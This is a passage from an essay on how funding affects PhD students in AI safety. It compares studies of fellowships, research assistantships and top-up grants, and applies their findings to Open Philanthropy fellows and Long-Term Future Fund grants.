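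Safety fellows were also an unusually select group. For the tenth of students in the study who published the most, the award did not increase the number of papers, though it may have led to more citations. Open Philanthropy's fellows may have been closer to that top tenth than to the average student, and might have done well with any kind of funding. The study also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the prestige of winning, and the Open Philanthropy fellowship offered some of both.

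Blume-Kohout and Adhikari (2016), in *Training the scientific workforce*, came to a less favourable conclusion about fellowships. They studied new US biomedical PhDs using instrumental variables, a technique for isolating differences in funding that don't simply reflect differences between students. Graduates who had mainly been research assistants were more likely to take research jobs in the US than those who had mainly held fellowships or traineeships. *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients* puts the gap at 4.6 to 11 percentage points and gives as a likely reason that an assistant's work contributes directly to the professor's output, so the professor has more to gain from training and managing an assistant than a student with outside money.

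That is the same incentive Parenthetically Speaking described from the professor's side, and it should be stronger when the student's topic is also unfamiliar to the advisor. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies made different comparisons. Graddy-Reed and colleagues compared winners of one prestigious award with people who nearly won it, across all of science and engineering, and most of their students got the award early in the PhD. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari compared whole types of funding in biomedicine, where most research happens in a professor's laboratory. A safety student who runs experiments on language models with a shared codebase and expensive computers is more like the biomedical students, and would lose more by working apart from the group than a student who proves theorems.

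A study from Italy comes fairly close to the question of top-up grants, which neither of the other studies addresses. Nisticò's *The Effect of PhD Funding on Postdegree Research Career and Publication Productivity* (2018) compared PhD graduates who had received funding with those who had not. The funded students were modestly more likely to pursue a research career and published modestly more within a few years of graduating. During the PhD they spent more time on research and less on outside jobs, which is what the Long-Term Future Fund hoped for when it replaced Turner's teaching income. Some of the gap may exist because stronger applicants got the funding. Going from nothing to a stipend is also a bigger change than going from a low stipend to a comfortable one, so the benefit of a top-up is probably smaller still.
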